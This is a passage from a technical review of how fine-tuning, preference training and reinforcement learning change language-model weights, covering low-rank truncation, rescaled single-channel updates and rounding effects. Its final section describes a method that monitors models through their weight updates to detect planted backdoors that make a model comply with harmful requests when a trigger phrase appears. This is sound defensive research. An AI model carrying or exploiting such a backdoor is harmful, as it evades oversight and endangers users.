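| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 36.7 |

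PrinMix's lead over Delta-CoMe is small except on AIME, where a 6.7-point difference is only two of the 30 problems. The failures of the simpler methods are more informative. Truncation kept about 80% of the coding model's gain on HumanEval but only a tenth of the distilled reasoning model's gain on MATH-500, and it left the mathematics model well below its base.

Xiong and colleagues point to the size of the updates, since the median norm of the distilled model's update is 6.5 times that of the coding model's. This could explain why BitDelta destroyed the distilled model. Keeping only the signs of an update leaves an error of 36% of its energy, or 60% of its norm. In the smaller model of the same series, the update is 19% of the size of the weights, so the error would be about 12% of their size, close to the random change that ruined Qwen3-0.6B in Altaf's damage test. But size can't be the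 only factor, because BitDelta worked fairly well on the 14-billion-parameter version, which scored 82.8 on MATH-500 compared with 87.4 uncompressed.

### Narrow tasks need fewer channels

Fine-tuning on example answers can produce an update that needs only dozens of singular directions rather than hundreds. In *PHLoRA*, Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025) truncated the weight updates from fully fine-tuned Amazon Nova models and turned them into LoRA adapters. Each model was fine-tuned on one task at a time, such as answering questions about financial tables or medicine. Keeping 32 directions preserved only 35–44% of the energy, yet most scores stayed within about two points of full fine-tuning. For example, Nova Micro's accuracy on medical exam questions was 60.8% with 32 directions and 60.5% with the full update.

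The base models scored close to zero on several of these tasks because the prompts didn't specify an answer format. Much of what fine-tuning added was therefore probably the format, which may be easy to store in a few channels. But on the financial questions, Nova Pro's score on exact match, a stricter measure, fell from 62.5% to 55.2% with 32 channels and was still only 61.0% with 512.

Vasani and colleagues conclude that energy alone is not a reliable way to choose the number of channels. The contrast with Llama 2 7B Chat, where 128 channels weren't enough, supports this conclusion.

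Truncation can also overstate how many channels a task needs, since ordinary fine-tuning doesn't necessarily put the useful part of an update into its strongest channels. Ping and colleagues trained a mathematics model with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. On GSM8K, LoRA with 128 channels scored 58.3, while the update from full fine-tuning scored 54.8 when truncated to 128 channels and 65.4 when left whole. For code, the truncated update scored higher than LoRA on HumanEval (26.2 compared with 17.6), so neither method reliably gives the minimum number of channels needed.

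### One channel after reinforcement learning

RL gives a strikingly different result. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the strongest channel of the update to each matrix. They then multiplied it by a factor α, chosen so that its norm matched that of the whole update:

W₀ + ασ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, where α = ‖ΔW‖_F / σ₁

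On average, the resulting models reached 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy. The experiments covered several RL algorithms and models with up to 32 billion parameters.

The factor α is the square root of the stable rank, ‖ΔW‖_F²/σ₁². In one set of updates, from the RL algorithm DAPO, the top channel had 19.3% of the update's norm, which is under 4% of its energy. Rescaling therefore made it about five times as strong as it was after training. Ordinary truncation, by contrast, leaves the channels it keeps at their original strength.

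By the measure in the Eckart–Young theorem, the rescaled channel is a terrible approximation. The squared distance between it and the full update is

‖ΔW − ασ₁u₁v₁ᵀ‖_F² = 2‖ΔW‖_F² (1 − 1/α)

For α = 5.2, the rescaled version's distance from the RL model's weights is 127% of the update's norm. The base model's distance is 100%, so its weights are closer to the RL model's than the rescaled version's are. Yet the rescaled version reasons about as well as the RL model, which shows that the energy an approximation captures can be a poor guide to the behaviour it keeps.

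A channel's strength matters as well as its direction. When Cai and colleagues varied the strength, accuracy rose quickly at first and peaked at about 0.7 times the full rescaling, or roughly 3.6 times the channel's original strength if α was about 5. This may be because many channels of an RL update push the model's behaviour the same way, so amplifying one could make up for the missing push from the others. Consistent with this, several other strong channels also substantially improved reasoning when tested alone, though less than the top one did.

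### How strong is the evidence for one channel?

Keeping one channel per matrix still leaves many channels across the whole model. Qwen3 8B, for example, has 252 attention and feed-forward matrices, so its "rank-1" version contains 252 separate changes, each with its own input and output direction.

The 99% figure is also lenient, because it is the rescaled version's accuracy divided by the RL model's, without first subtracting the base model's accuracy from each. If RL raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, the unchanged base model would score 75% on this measure. A test on which the model starts near zero is more convincing. Cai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play a simple form of poker by having it play against itself, then tested it against another language model. Its win rate was 3% early in training and 65% at the end, and the single-channel version won 62% of games.

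The table shows the results of applying the method to other kinds of training, with accuracy on MATH-500 given as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy. In on-policy distillation, a stronger model guides a student model on the student's own answers instead of supplying answers to copy.

| Training | Top channel | Top 1% | Top 10% | Top 50% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL (DAPO) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
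| DPO | 62 | 72 | 75 | 88 | 93 |
| On-policy distillation | 56 | 65 | 72 | 80 | 89 |
| SFT | 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 47 |
| Ordinary distillation | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 23 |

The last two rows are probably not a reliable measure of how many channels those models need. The distilled model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which Xiong and colleagues also truncated. Their version kept roughly 110 channels in the large attention matrices and lost most of its gain, but it still scored 72.2 on MATH-500, or 84% of the full model's accuracy. Cai and colleagues kept about three times as many channels in their 10% version and got 3%. That is far below what the base model can do, so their model had stopped working rather than only losing its new skill.

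Rescaling could explain the collapse with one channel. The distilled model's updates had an average norm of 21, so putting all of that into one channel would create a huge change in a single direction. Rescaling can't explain the failure with the top 90% of channels, because they hold nearly all of an update's energy and leave almost nothing to rescale. Something else must have gone wrong in that case, perhaps in how the team rebuilt or tested the models. The RL result doesn't depend on these rows, but the size of its contrast with SFT does.

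Cai and colleagues also found that the top output direction changes along a fairly straight path during training, and used this to predict the final update early. They fitted a line relating the scaled direction to accuracy at saved checkpoints, then extended it to the expected final accuracy. For DAPO training of Qwen3 8B, the prediction made after 40% of training raised the average score on six benchmarks from 46.3 to 53.3, compared with 53.4 after full training. With two other RL algorithms, the prediction recovered about two-thirds and just under half of the remaining gain. The fit used test accuracy on MATH-500, one of the six benchmarks, so the comparison slightly favours the prediction.

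### What the other channels do

In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the channels that aren't needed to restore mathematical performance matter for other skills. They found that these channels hold almost all of the update's energy, and that the top channel is too weak to have much effect without rescaling. They then compared five trained models with versions that kept only the rescaled top channel. The tests covered following instructions (IF-Eval), general knowledge (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro) and safety (SafetyBench). The table gives the change in score, in percentage points.

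| Model | IF-Eval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | −3.5 | −3.1 | −3.4 | −4.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | −7.2 | −3.1 | −2.8 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | −6.6 | −3.1 | −3.8 | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | +3.0 | −2.6 | −3.5 | −3.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | −3.2 | +6.3 | +6.5 | +20.9 |

Sixteen of the 20 scores fell, mostly by three to five points. Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math improved at following instructions, and the Llama model improved on everything except following instructions. Ye and colleagues attribute the Llama result to the model's training, which combined RL with two rounds of SFT. Keeping one channel removes most of the SFT update, so it may simply restore abilities that SFT had damaged. They don't claim that this model's reasoning survived the edit.

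They conclude from the other four models that the weaker channels preserve general knowledge and skills. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because it removes the weaker channels and also makes the top one several times stronger. The amplified channel could easily do damage of its own.

The scores for Qwen2.5-7B-R1 support this second explanation. Its single-channel version scored 74.6 on IF-Eval, 71.2 on MMLU and 73.2 on SafetyBench. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the model that RL started from, scored 78.7, 74.6 and 78.3 respectively. If the loss came only from missing channels, we would expect the scores to move back towards the starting model's, not drop below them. The weaker channels might be needed to offset harm from the top one. Testing the top channel at its original strength would be a simpler way to find out.

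Ye and colleagues also removed the weaker channels during training. Every ten steps of RL on an arithmetic puzzle, they replaced the accumulated update with its top channel and continued from there. Two models trained this way earned clearly lower rewards than with normal RL, but their accuracy on new puzzles was only slightly lower. The researchers suggest that the weaker channels mostly help the model earn reward on its training problems. Safety scores fell here too, and again the cause could be either the missing channels or the repeated edits.

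### Shrinking the tail of a chat update

Wu and colleagues looked for a part of the update they could remove to improve the model, rather than asking how much they could remove before it got worse. Instruct models are more likely than base models to solve a problem on the first attempt, but often less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. The researchers therefore hoped to recover some of the base model's variety by partly undoing the update.

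Timber computes the entropy effective rank of ΔW and rounds it up to get K. It keeps the top K singular directions unchanged and multiplies the singular values of the rest by λ, usually 0.2. This reportedly raised the average score on five benchmarks by 0.4 to 1.7 points for all seven Llama and Qwen3 models tested. The largest gain, for Llama 3.1 8B, came mostly from one common-sense test.

They say they chose λ by its score on a separate mathematics test. But for every model, the value they report also has the highest average on the five benchmarks of the three values they tried, so selection may have inflated the gains.

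In the comparison with plain truncation, removing the weakest 20% of channels from the update to Qwen3-8B removed 2.6% of the update's energy. The average score was 74.6, compared with 74.1 for the unedited model, so the chat model's performance on these tests did not depend on those channels.

Altaf retested Timber on Qwen3-0.6B. The effective rank of an update is close to that of noise, so the cutoff is very high. In this model, Timber keeps 83% of the channels and 98.9% of the energy, so the edit changes only about 1% of the energy. The table shows the results on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. Pass@1 is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and pass@8 is the chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

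| Edit | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 85.1 |
| Timber, tail × 0.2 | 62.3 | 85.3 |
| Timber, tail × 0.5 | 63.1 | 85.9 |
| Everything beyond the stable rank × 0.5 | 62.9 | 86.9 |
| Whole update × 0.75 | 65.8 | 87.8 |

Neither version of Timber, which shrinks selected channels of the update, had a measurable effect here. Shrinking the whole update by about a quarter raised pass@1 by 3.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.4 to 4.5.

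Wu and colleagues reported that this model gained 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Altaf found changes of 0.4 to 0.9 points at three values of λ, with intervals of about three points either way, so a gain of one to three points is still possible. Altaf's prompts and answer limits also differed from those of Wu and colleagues. Shrinking the whole update didn't help on this test. A somewhat stronger reduction lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points, though the interval just included zero, and raised the chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts.

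Whether a smaller update helps seems to depend on the model and the task. When Wu and colleagues multiplied the whole Llama 3.2 1B update by 0.95, it helped slightly, but lower factors did harm. Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues study this kind of scaling separately in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, because instruction tuning can make a model forget earlier knowledge or talk too much.

Altaf also tested removing the tails completely, using the first 300 GSM8K problems. Removing Timber's tail made no measurable difference. Removing everything beyond the stable rank, which left about an eighth of the channels and 41% of the energy, lowered pass@1 by 4.2 points. The base model can already solve many of these problems, so the small loss doesn't show that an eighth of the channels are enough to keep everything the chat model learned.

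### When an update is low rank in function

We can reasonably call an update low rank in function if a few of its channels are enough to restore a particular behaviour. Anyone making this claim needs to name the test and state whether the channels were rescaled. The test matters because the same channels may restore one skill and lose another. Rescaling matters because the top channel of an RL update is probably too weak to do much at its original strength, so the accurate claim is that its direction is sufficient when amplified.

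The claim seems most likely to hold when the base model can already almost do the task. Cai and colleagues found that the base model came close to the RL model's accuracy when it continued from only the first 20 tokens of an answer by the single-channel version. The change it needed was therefore small, even though the update's energy was spread over thousands of channels. The formatting that the Nova models learned may be a similar case. General chat, code and mathematics training seems to teach more than this, and copying those updates well takes hundreds of channels.

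A channel that is sufficient for the new behaviour may not be necessary for it. If many channels of an RL update have similar effects, a model could lose its strongest channel and reason just as well. Removing the top channel from each matrix and rescaling the rest to the original norm would test this. If accuracy held up, the new behaviour would be spread across the whole update, with each channel producing a weak version of it.

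## How do supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning differ?

The three methods differ most clearly in how much they change the weights. SFT typically changes them 6 to 250 times as much as the DPO or RL stage that follows it. Researchers have also reported that RL changes fewer weights than SFT and disturbs the strongest singular directions less, but a smaller update would have both effects whatever the training method. No measurement of the singular values reliably distinguishes the three methods.

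### Update size and stable rank by stage

In the training chains of Qi and colleagues, the relative update size is 0.6–29% for SFT and 0.03–0.7% for the later DPO or RL stages. The table shows ten of these chains and gives stable ranks as numbers of channels, averaged over all matrices. The values in the noise column come from applying the formula for a random matrix to the shapes of each model's matrices.

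| Model | SFT size | Stable rank | Next stage | Size | Stable rank | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.6% | 11 | DPO | 0.03% | 24 | 1,080 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.9% | 64 | RL | 0.1% | 20 | 1,170 |
| Eurus 2 7B | 2.4% | 60 | RL | 0.1% | 11 | 1,080 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 3.0% | 64 | RL | 0.2% | 18 | 1,260 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.8% | 20 | DPO | 0.7% | 27 | 1,170 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.3% | 156 | DPO | 0.2% | 20 | 1,260 |
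| MiMo 7B | 18.9% | 382 | RL | 0.3% | 69 | 1,100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.2% | 82 | RL | 0.1% | 11 | 480 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 24.8% | 200 | DPO and RL | 0.2% | 26 | 1,260 |
| Klear-Reasoner 8B | 29.0% | 278 | RL | 0.2% | 89 | 1,130 |

All the updates are much more concentrated than noise. In eight of the ten chains, the later update is more concentrated than the SFT update. But stable rank tends to rise with update size even among the SFT updates, so size could explain this difference as well as the training method.

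Two updates to Qwen2.5-Math-7B are nearly equal in relative size but differ in stable rank. A light SFT update had a relative size of 0.6% and a stable rank of 11, while RAFT, an RL method that trains a model on the best of its own answers, gave an update of 0.5% with a stable rank of 21. Two other RL runs from the same base both gave updates of about 0.1%, with stable ranks of 7 and 30. RL alone is therefore a poor predictor of an update's stable rank.

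Rounding makes the smallest updates hard to interpret. In Altaf's OLMo 2 1B stages, the DPO and RL updates have stable ranks of 0.012–0.013 of full rank, compared with 0.080 for SFT. This isn't good evidence that DPO and RL concentrate their changes more, because only 13% of the DPO update's directions and 3% of the RL update's exceed the rounding floor. Many of the later updates in the table are just as small.

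Comparing a base model with a finished chat model mostly shows the effect of SFT, because the later updates are so much smaller. In OLMo 3 7B Think, the DPO and RL stages together have less than 0.01% of the SFT update's energy, and the total change from the base model has a stable rank of 200, the same as the SFT update alone. Altaf found the same in OLMo 2 1B, where the total change matched the SFT update in size and shape to within 0.001. Studying DPO or RL therefore requires the checkpoints between stages.

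The learning rate and number of training steps can explain why RL updates are small. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Zhu and colleagues ran their own experiments in *The Path Not Taken* for 150 to 320 rounds of four AdamW steps each, with a learning rate of 0.000001. Over 320 rounds, or 1,280 steps, a weight of 0.02 could move by about 6.4% if every step went the same way, or by 0.18% if the steps went in random directions. Most of the measured RL updates, at 0.1–0.5%, are much closer to the lower figure. SFT often uses higher learning rates and far more examples.

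### How an update can be sparse and still have full rank

Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) compared seven RL algorithms and, according to Qi and colleagues, found that RL changes only 5–30% of a model's parameters. Yet the same updates had 99.2–99.8% of the maximum rank. An update can be both sparse and nearly full-rank because sparsity depends on how many entries are nonzero, while rank is the number of independent directions. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 identity matrix has full rank, although only 0.02% of its entries are nonzero.

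Sparsity limits rank only if the nonzero entries fall in a few rows or columns. If 5% of the entries in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix change, each row has about 205 changed entries on average. The rows will almost certainly be linearly independent unless they follow a shared pattern.

Rounding can also turn a dense, low-rank update into a sparse, high-rank one. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has 0.01 in both diagonal positions and 0.05 in the other two, and training adds 0.0001 to every entry. The true update has rank one. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.000061 apart, so the change rounds to two steps, or 0.000122. Near 0.05, the gap is 0.000244, and the stored values stay the same because 0.0001 is less than half of it. The stored update is therefore 0.000122 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, which gives it rank two.

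We can estimate how much sparsity rounding alone would produce. A stored weight changes only if the update exceeds half a bf16 step, which averages about 0.28% of the weight. If the weights and the updates both followed normal distributions and were independent, an update of relative size r would leave this share of the weights unchanged:

(2/π) arctan(0.0028/r)

The table compares this estimate with counts by Zhu and colleagues and by Altaf.

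| Update | Relative size | Estimated unchanged | Measured unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-Reasoner, SFT | 29% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, SFT | 19.2% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 15% | 14% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 0.4% | 39% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B, RL | 0.3% | 48% | 52% |
| Klear-Reasoner, RL | 0.2% | 61% | 70% |
| DeepScaleR, RL | 0.1% | 78% | 54% |

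The estimate is close in most cases, although it uses no information about the training method. DeepScaleR is the exception, possibly because of the file format. If one of the two files held 32-bit numbers, the threshold would come from the 0.1% tolerance that Zhu and colleagues use rather than from rounding, and the estimate would fall to 50%. Overall, RL updates are about as sparse as random updates of the same size.

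An SFT update can look as sparse as an RL update. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu and colleagues found one SFT run that left 60% of the weights unchanged and one RL run that left only 47% unchanged. They used a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, which overstates sparsity. For DeepScaleR it gives 77%, compared with the 54% that Zhu and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues also followed two models through RL and saw the sparsity gradually fall, as one would expect from a growing update.

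### The theory that RL avoids the principal directions

Zhu and colleagues argue that the sparsity has a deeper cause. In their theory, SFT changes the principal directions of a weight matrix, those with the largest singular values, while RL avoids them. They focus on RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. Their explanation has three steps, which they call gates.

The first gate limits the size of each step. In on-policy RL, a model trains on answers it has just written, so each step makes some of its existing answers more likely and others less likely. Zhu and colleagues prove that a small step of this kind changes the model's output distribution only slightly. They measure the change by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL divergence is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where the matrix F describes how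 sensitive the output is to each direction of change. If the divergence is at most K and every relevant direction has a sensitivity of at least μ, then

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

The second gate concerns the direction of the step. A fixed limit on the KL divergence allows larger moves in directions that affect the output less. With K = 0.005, for instance, a step can have a length of 0.1 in a direction with sensitivity 1, but only 0.01 in a direction with sensitivity 100. Zhu and colleagues argue that the principal directions of a pretrained model are the sensitive ones, so RL moves elsewhere. They also cite Wedin's theorem, which limits how far an update can rotate the span of the k strongest singular vectors. The largest angle θ satisfies

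sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value of the update.

The third gate is bf16 rounding, which hides small changes. Zhu and colleagues believe that RL changes the weights it avoids only slightly, so those weights appear unchanged.

The second gate is the weakest part of the argument. Wedin's theorem holds for any small update, including a random one, so it doesn't imply that RL avoids particular directions. The limit on the KL divergence applies to single steps, and AdamW doesn't set its steps according to their effect on the output. Measurements are therefore needed to establish whether RL avoids the principal directions.

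### Where the changed weights are

Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and algorithms. In the 13th layer, the sets of changed weights had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix. If each run had changed the same number of weights at random positions, the similarity would have been 0.37 to 0.47. The changed weights also formed stripes along certain rows or columns. These stripes appeared early in training and stayed in place. They conclude that the pretrained model itself steers RL towards particular weights.

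But all five runs start with the same weights, and bf16 rounds away changes in large weights more often than in small ones. Independent random updates would therefore tend to change the same stored weights. Under the assumptions of the estimate above, such updates would have a similarity of about 0.55 in the query matrix, compared with the measured 0.58 and the chance value of 0.43. Rounding could account for around four-fifths of the excess over chance. It may also explain the stripes if some rows or columns contain smaller weights than others.

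Rounding also complicates the evidence on principal directions. To find the principal weights, Zhu and colleagues approximate the base matrix with its strongest channels and select the largest entries in the approximation. RL changed fewer of these weights than chance would predict, and more of the weights with the smallest magnitudes. However, principal weights tend to be large, so rounding hides changes in them more often.

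Small weights change more easily, so the analysis excludes principal weights that are also small. The overlap with RL's changes then falls further, but the exclusion doesn't remove the effect of rounding, because the remaining principal weights are larger still. A fairer test would compare principal weights with other weights of the same magnitude, or keep the full 32-bit values.

They found the same pattern in models trained with RL to use tools, and in two versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with DPO and SimPO, a related preference method. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so the argument about on-policy steps doesn't directly cover it. The common factor is probably that all these updates are small.

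### Three interventions

Zhu and colleagues also tested the theory by changing the model or the training. In the first experiment, they rotated the value matrix in some layers of Qwen3-4B-Base and applied the opposite rotation to the output matrix, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In one layer they also reordered the attention heads. The weights that RL then changed in these layers overlapped with those it changed in an ordinary run no more than expected by chance, while the overlap in other layers stayed high.

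They take this as causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers RL, but rounding could also explain it. A rotation mixes the entries of a matrix, which changes the positions of large and small weights and therefore the pattern of rounding. It also keeps the singular values the same and rotates the singular vectors with the matrix, so if RL avoids the principal directions, it could still avoid them after the rotation. The experiment shows that the positions of the changed weights depend on the coordinates, which would be true under either explanation.

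The second experiment used RL to train only selected weights of the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. Progress, measured by how quickly the model's outputs moved away from those of the starting model, was slowest when only the half of the weights with the highest principal scores was trained. Training the non-principal and low-magnitude weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed ordinary RL and reached similar accuracy. This is better evidence because it tests which weights must change for the model to learn. But changing the bf16 value of a large weight takes a larger update, so rounding may also have slowed the run that trained only principal weights.

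In the third experiment, they compared LoRA with PiSSA, a variant whose trainable factors start as the strongest channels of the pretrained matrix. They tried three ranks and three learning rates on the distilled model, and three learning rates on Llama 3.2 3B. PiSSA gave no clear benefit, and it often collapsed earlier than LoRA at high learning rates. This fits the theory, but PiSSA's factors also start out much larger than LoRA's. The update is a product of two factors, so a small change to one has a larger effect when the other is large. A comparison at equal update size would show whether the strongest channels themselves cause the instability.

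### Does update size explain the contrast?

*The Path Not Taken* compares the two training stages of Klear-Reasoner. SFT visibly rotated the strongest singular directions and changed the singular values, while RL barely affected either. But the SFT update is 29% of the size of the weights, and the RL update is 0.2%. By Wedin's theorem, an update about 145 times as large can rotate the same directions much further. Shrinking the SFT update to the size of the RL update and measuring the rotation again would control for this difference.

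In the follow-up paper *ISO*, Zhu and colleagues measured the share of an update's energy that changes the singular values and divided it by the share expected for a random direction. This ratio doesn't depend on the update's size. In a long RL run on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged between 1.02 and 1.35, depending on the type of matrix, so RL changed the singular values about as much as a random update of the same size would. Zhu and colleagues accept that this shows no strong tendency of RL to preserve the spectrum.

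For the SFT stage before it, the ratios were between 89 and 1,364. Size alone can't explain this difference, which agrees with the ratio of about 490 implied by Qi and colleagues' measurements of the same update. But this model is one of only two in their set with a lot of rescaling. In the eight other SFT updates with an undisputed parent, the diagonal part holds at most 0.7% of the energy, compared with at most 0.5% in RL. The amount of rescaling therefore distinguishes heavy distillation from everything else more than it distinguishes SFT from RL.

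Qi and colleagues similarly found no clear division between algorithms in how the update's energy splits among its three parts. For example, in the two Qwen2.5-Math-7B updates of similar size, the diagonal part holds less than 0.05% of the energy, and the out-of-frame part holds 55% with SFT and 56% with RAFT. The largest shift in a singular value averages 0.04% with SFT and 0.02% with RAFT.

On this evidence, size and rounding explain most but not all of the reported contrast. The experiment with selected weights suggests that RL can work without changing many of the principal weights, but nobody seems to have run it with SFT at the same learning rate and number of steps. There is even less evidence on preference training. In Altaf's experiment with half-swapped preferences, the update was nearly the same whether or not the model learned a preference, so any trace of the method itself must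 be subtle.

### Does RL undo part of SFT?

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, argue that RL repairs damage from SFT by partly reversing the rotations SFT caused. They trained Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-7B on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, then as 11, 12 and 13 when they tested whether the models could generalise.

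| Accuracy under the new rule | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

By these figures, RL recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy Llama had lost and nearly all of Qwen's much smaller loss. Both models became somewhat worse at the original game during RL. When SFT had run too long, RL could no longer restore the lost accuracy.

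To test the role of rotation, Jin and colleagues replaced the RL models' singular vectors with those of the SFT models. Accuracy under the new rule fell from 16.2% to 10.6% in Llama and from 19.8% to 19.0% in Qwen. They see this as proof that RL's directions are essential. However, as in the similar swap in *ISO*, restoring the SFT vectors undoes nearly the whole RL update, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that RL had reversed the earlier rotation. RL could have repaired the behaviour with entirely new changes.

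They also found that the rotation curves for SFT and RL are almost identical, but do not explain why. If both curves measure the distance from the base model, this may be because the RL model contains the whole SFT update plus a much smaller one, so its total rotation would be nearly the same. The paper is an unfinished draft, with notes to its authors still in the text, so its results need some caution.

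Qi and colleagues tested for a reversal more directly by computing the cosine similarity between the off-diagonal parts of each SFT update and the update that followed it. A value of −1 would mean that the later update pointed in exactly the opposite direction to the SFT update, and 0 would mean that the two were perpendicular. Of 12 pairs, six had significantly negative values, three had weakly positive ones, and three were indistinguishable from chance. No cosine exceeded 0.008.

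Cosines this small can still be statistically significant because a weight matrix has millions of entries. Two random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices typically have a cosine of about ±0.0002. But the amount of the SFT update reversed is very small. If an RL update is 1% as large as the SFT update and their cosine is −0.008, RL undoes 0.008% of the SFT update. The largest later update in the set is about 17% as large as its SFT update, and at the same cosine it would undo 0.14%.

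The negative values may not be specific to RL either. Some of the SFT update is random variation from the last few batches, which any further training could partly average out. A second round of SFT on new data would be a good control. Rounding in the released SFT file can also create a negative cosine if RL began from a more precise copy of the weights, because the rounding error would then appear in the two updates with opposite signs.

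In the released models, RL mostly adds changes that are nearly perpendicular to those from SFT. RL could reverse more of the SFT change in the card-game models, which Jin and colleagues deliberately overtrained on one narrow task. Computing the same cosine for those models would show whether it does.

### Separate runs from the same base

Updates from separate training runs are also close to perpendicular, whichever method produced them. Qi and colleagues compared pairs of models trained from the same base. Excluding one exceptional pair, they found cosines of 0.003 to 0.037 between two RL updates, 0.009 to 0.146 between an SFT and an RL update, and 0.022 for their one pair of SFT updates. All these values are above chance, so the updates point slightly in the same direction.

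This is compatible with the finding that different RL runs change many of the same weights, because two runs can change the same weights in different directions. A count of changed weights ignores the sign and size of each change.

Wu and colleagues also found that pairs of RL updates were nearly perpendicular, which they blame for their failure to merge RL models. Merging two 7-billion-parameter RL models lowered accuracy on GSM8K, while merging two SFT models raised it. Their explanation is doubtful because the one pair of SFT updates that Qi and colleagues measured is nearly perpendicular too. Merging RL models also doesn't always fail. In *ISO*, simply adding the updates of three RL specialists gave an average score of 61.9 on ten tests, compared with 60.8 for the best single specialist.

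### The apparent match between SFT and RL in Qwen3-14B

The exception is the pair of UniReason models, one trained with SFT and the other with RL from the same starting point. Their updates had a cosine similarity of 0.98 and almost equal norms. Qi and colleagues infer that the choice of algorithm has almost no effect on the direction of the update when the data and the amount of training match.

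The match almost certainly arose because Qi and colleagues subtracted the wrong model. They list the parent as Qwen3-14B, the released chat model, while Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base. Zhu and colleagues found that 68.3% of the RL model's weights were identical to those of the parent they used. Qi and colleagues measured a difference of 8.25% from theirs, which should leave only about 2% of the weights unchanged. The two teams can't have compared the RL model with the same parent, and the one that shares two-thirds of its weights must be the real one. This holds even if one team mislabelled its files.

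The size of the cosine also fits this explanation. If D is the difference between the two Qwen models, then the measured updates are D + s for SFT and D + r for RL, where s and r are the changes that training really made. Suppose r is negligible and s is perpendicular to D. The cosine is then the ratio of the two norms:

‖D‖ / ‖D + s‖ ≈ 8.25 / 8.4 = 0.98

Qi and colleagues found the same value. The match therefore reflects Qwen's own post-training, which is part of both measured updates, and isn't evidence that SFT and RL learn the same thing.

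The same problem probably affects SkyRL-Agent-WebResearch-8B, an RL model trained to do research on the web. Qi and colleagues list its parent as Qwen3-8B-Base, while Zhu and colleagues list the chat model Qwen3-8B. Qi and colleagues measured an update of 8.1% with a stable rank of 193, compared with updates of 0.1–0.5% and stable ranks of 7–30 for their four RL updates from undisputed base models. The chat model is the more likely parent, but the evidence is weaker because Zhu and colleagues give no count of unchanged weights for the SkyRL model.

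The UniReason pair gives the opposite result when compared with the right parent. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and RL left 68.3%, although Zhu and colleagues describe the two models as matched on mathematics. These shares correspond to updates of roughly 0.9% for SFT and 0.15% for RL, by the rounding estimate. SFT therefore seems to have changed the weights several times as much as RL to reach similar skill. The true cosine between the two updates remains unknown, but anyone could compute it from the public files.

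## What do the strongest directions of an update represent?

Some of an update's strongest directions respond to one specific thing in the fine-tuning data, such as a secret trigger phrase. But in released chat models, most have no single clear meaning. The directions that matter most for safety training also seem to matter for learning in general.

### Monitoring a model through its update

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use singular vectors to detect unusual inputs without access to the fine-tuning data. The method has four steps:

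1. Compute the update to the attention output matrix and the down matrix in each layer. These two matrices write into the hidden state, so their output directions can be compared with it directly.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each update, or 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between any token's hidden state and each direction.
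4. Flag any new input with a token outside these ranges, then widen the ranges to include it.

If ordinary conversations are independent samples, the nth has a 1/n chance of setting a new high along any one direction and the same chance of setting a new low, so with t directions the expected false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three layers, which gives a 32-layer model 1,160 directions. They also keep separate ranges for the user's and the model's tokens, which doubles t, so the limit after 45,000 conversations is about 10%. The actual rate was below 1%, probably in part because a conversation that is extreme along one direction is often extreme along others.

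### Detecting planted behaviours

The first tests used backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. The table shows how often the method flagged either a prompt with a trigger or the model's answer to it.

| Training | Trigger | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | four of the five types | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA | any one of three words | 67% | 0.2% |
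| Full fine-tuning | one phrase, or two together | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | either of two phrases | 93% | 0.6% |
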